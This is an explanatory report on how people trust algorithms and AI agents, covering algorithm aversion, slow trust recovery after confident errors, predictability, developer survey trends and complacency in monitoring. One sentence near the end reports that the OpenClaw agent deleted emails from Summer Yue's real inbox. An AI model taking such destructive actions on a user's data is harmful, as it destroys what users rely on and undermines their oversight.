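Before the main task, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the correct answers. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the answers, and a third group did both. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

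People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. In the practice round, the model was off by an average of 23 percentiles and the participants by 27. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 to 2.6, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among those who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

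Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among those least likely to choose it. The result was similar when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. It also held in two experiments on airline passenger numbers, where people's forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's. The effect appears to have been weaker in those two experiments, so a large enough advantage in accuracy may overcome some of the aversion.

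### Why other experiments found the opposite

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below the true weight) and let them revise their guess. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the others that it came from people in an earlier study. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

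weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it came from an algorithm and 30% when it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would therefore move to 152 if the advice came from an algorithm and 149 if it came from people. Logg and colleagues found similar differences when participants predicted the chart positions of songs and whether two strangers would find each other attractive. The 119 researchers who tried to predict the attraction result expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

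The two sets of experiments mostly agree once we account for whether participants had already seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues' participants had not. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen the model make a mistake also preferred it or had no clear preference.

People are also less willing to rely on an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Experts can be particularly reluctant to take advice. When 70 US national security professionals made forecasts, they gave little weight to advice from any source. With advice from an algorithm, they were less accurate than members of the public.

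Trust also depends on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. They tend to accept it for detecting fraud but resist it for therapy or job interviews. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a mild average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Reactions varied so much with context that this average poorly predicts how people will respond to a particular tool.

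People who use an agent every day will see it make mistakes, so they are more like Dietvorst and colleagues' participants than like people taking one piece of advice from an unfamiliar algorithm.

### How slowly trust recovers

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked trust through a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence level from a simulated AI system. For each question, they decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and learned the result. The system was normally right 70% of the time and was more confident when it was right.

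For one group, the system gave wrong answers to questions 11 through 15 with confidence of at least 70%, then went back to normal. This group bet an average of 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors. They also judged fewer answers correctly (78%, compared with 89%) and earned less after the errors (4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2).

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no clear effect, but three lowered people's bets. After five, people recovered their ability to tell when the system was right sooner than their willingness to bet on it. Over the last 20 questions, they judged 90% of answers correctly, close to the 92% in the group that saw no confident errors, but they still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with that group's 6.8.

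Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were all in maths or all in trivia, bets on the other subject fell a little more than half as much as bets on the subject with the errors. By contrast, in the industrial research that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar but independent ones. A general-purpose assistant has the same name and chat window for every subject, so a wrong answer about tax could plausibly make a user doubt its recipes.

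The sessions lasted less than seven minutes on average, so "slow" recovery means dozens of questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction. Their participants were also playing for small sums with a simulated system, not relying on a language model for real work. An earlier experiment, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), found a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis. Trust rose as people watched an AI system perform accurately, but dropped after they had trusted it and it did worse than they would have done.

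Trust recovers slowly partly because people usually have to use a tool to find out that it has improved. A travel office that stops giving flight changes to an AI agent won't notice when an update fixes its errors. The office could let the agent propose changes without making them and compare its proposals with the clerks' decisions.

Lee and See report that people who expect automation to be perfect may reject it when they find that it isn't, so an impressive demonstration could make the first failure more damaging to trust. If a tool performs poorly at first, people go on trusting it less even after it becomes more reliable. In their later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output.

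### Do errors or surprises matter more?

Evidence suggests that when a tool is usually right, unpredictable errors damage trust more than frequent ones do. Lee and See cite experiments on industrial control in which a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one. Operators can learn to work around a constant fault, and people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance.

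The betting game also included a group for whom the system became more accurate but less predictable. It answered five questions in a row correctly, when it would normally have got three or four right, but reported only 10% to 40% confidence. Afterwards, these participants bet less than people who had seen only normal answers, and earned 4.2 cents per question instead of 5.2. Trust fell less than it did after confident errors, which made the system both less accurate and less predictable.

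These experiments measured trust over short periods, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people keep using an agent for months. A simple calculation shows why predictability could matter so much for continued use. Suppose that changing a flight by hand takes a clerk five minutes, checking an agent's work takes one minute and correcting an unnoticed mistake takes 30. For 100 trips, the work would take:

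| How the office handles 100 trips | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Clerks do everything | 500 minutes |
| Assistant A (90% right), with clerks doing the ten two-airline trips | 50 minutes |
| Assistant B (90% right, no pattern), with clerks checking every trip and redoing ten | 150 minutes |
| Assistant B, with no checks | 300 minutes |

Assistant B would save as much time as Assistant A only if it were right on more than 98% of trips, so that the office could stop checking. The comparison assumes that the clerks know Assistant A's weakness and that their checks catch every mistake. In practice, users often can't see a pattern in an assistant's mistakes, and a new version of the model may change it.

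The error rate still matters. Lee and See report some evidence that trust falls quickly once reliability drops below a certain level, although estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%. If an agent failed on half of all trips, clerks would have 250 minutes of work, five times as much as with Assistant A, even if the office could predict every failure.

### Why use can rise while trust falls

*What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews that Anthropic's Claude model conducted with 80,508 users in December 2025. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%). In a separate analysis of the same interviews, 37% of people described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of those had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it, but lawyers also reported the highest rates of actual benefit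 to their decisions.

In a study of active Claude users, concern about jobs predicted people's overall view of AI more strongly than concern about unreliability did. The study left out anyone who had given up on AI because of its mistakes, so it shows that many people put up with unreliability, but not how many have stopped using AI because of it.

The general public has different worries. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and their most common fears were job losses (64%) and becoming dependent on AI for thinking (56%). Part of the difference may be that people who use AI regularly have more chances to notice its errors, but the two studies also asked different questions.

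Software developers are using AI tools more but trusting them less, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 49,000 people in mid-2025. The table combines figures from ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) and Tech.co's *Survey*.

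| Share of developers who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| trust the accuracy of the results | 43% | 33% |
| distrust the accuracy of the results | 31% | 46% |
| have a favourable view of AI tools | 72% | 60% |

In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive gives slightly lower figures for trust, which also fell, from about 40% to 30%. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents to the Stack Overflow survey choose to take part and that Stack Overflow changed its question about use in 2025. The survey also doesn't follow the same people from year to year, so trust could have fallen partly because more sceptical developers started using the tools. All these figures predate the models released in 2026.

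This pattern may arise because developers can benefit from a tool without trusting it if its work is quick to check. Suppose a suggestion saves ten minutes when it is right and takes five minutes to test and discard when it is wrong. Using the tool then saves time overall if more than a third of its suggestions are right. However, The Decoder reports that most developers spend more time fixing AI-generated code than they expected. If a wrong suggestion wastes 20 minutes, more than two thirds of suggestions have to be right for the tool to save time.

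Anthropic's interviews suggest that AI still helps most users more than it hurts them. About 37% had saved time with AI, while 17% had lost time or found that the extra speed only made them busier. Those interviewed had chosen to keep using AI, so the results may be worse among everyone who has tried it.

Developers may also trust AI for some tasks and not others. According to The Decoder, they still turn to human experts when it matters. A developer could use AI every day for small scripts, distrust it on security, and answer "no" to a general question about its accuracy. If developers began using AI for harder work, their answers could become more negative even if they trusted it just as much on easy tasks. Testing this would require asking about trust separately for each kind of task.

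Pressure from employers could also raise use without raising trust, but these surveys provide little evidence of this. Stack Overflow asked developers whether they used AI tools, but not whether they had a choice. Favourable views may have fallen because more people were using the tools reluctantly, or because the novelty had worn off. There is better evidence that people use the tools because the output is easy to check or because they trust them for certain tasks, though none of the surveys measured how much each reason contributes.

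### When success makes people stop checking

A long run of successes can make people less likely to notice a failure. Lee and See describe experiments in which people monitored highly reliable automation. They noticed almost every failure when monitoring was their only task, but fewer when they had other work as well. Later experiments with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults had the same result, so inexperience doesn't explain the missed failures.

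This kind of complacency can reinforce itself, because people who trust a tool check it less often, notice fewer of its mistakes, and so trust it more. Personality doesn't seem to predict well who is at risk. In one experiment with automation whose reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4% of failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

Checking less is sometimes the right decision. If an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a clerk has to check 100 cases on average, instead of ten, to find one mistake. That much checking may not be worthwhile for $20 refunds, but it probably would be for changes to a live database.

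Users can't easily tell how far to trust a tool's good record. Fifty successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%, and they are evidence only about similar tasks. OpenClaw worked well for weeks on Summer Yue's small test inbox before it deleted emails from her real one.

Regularly doing a task by hand can help people stay alert when it is automated. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting failures once the automation resumed. A travel office could have its clerks handle some flight changes by hand each week, so that they remember what a correct booking looks like and can compare their results with the agent's.
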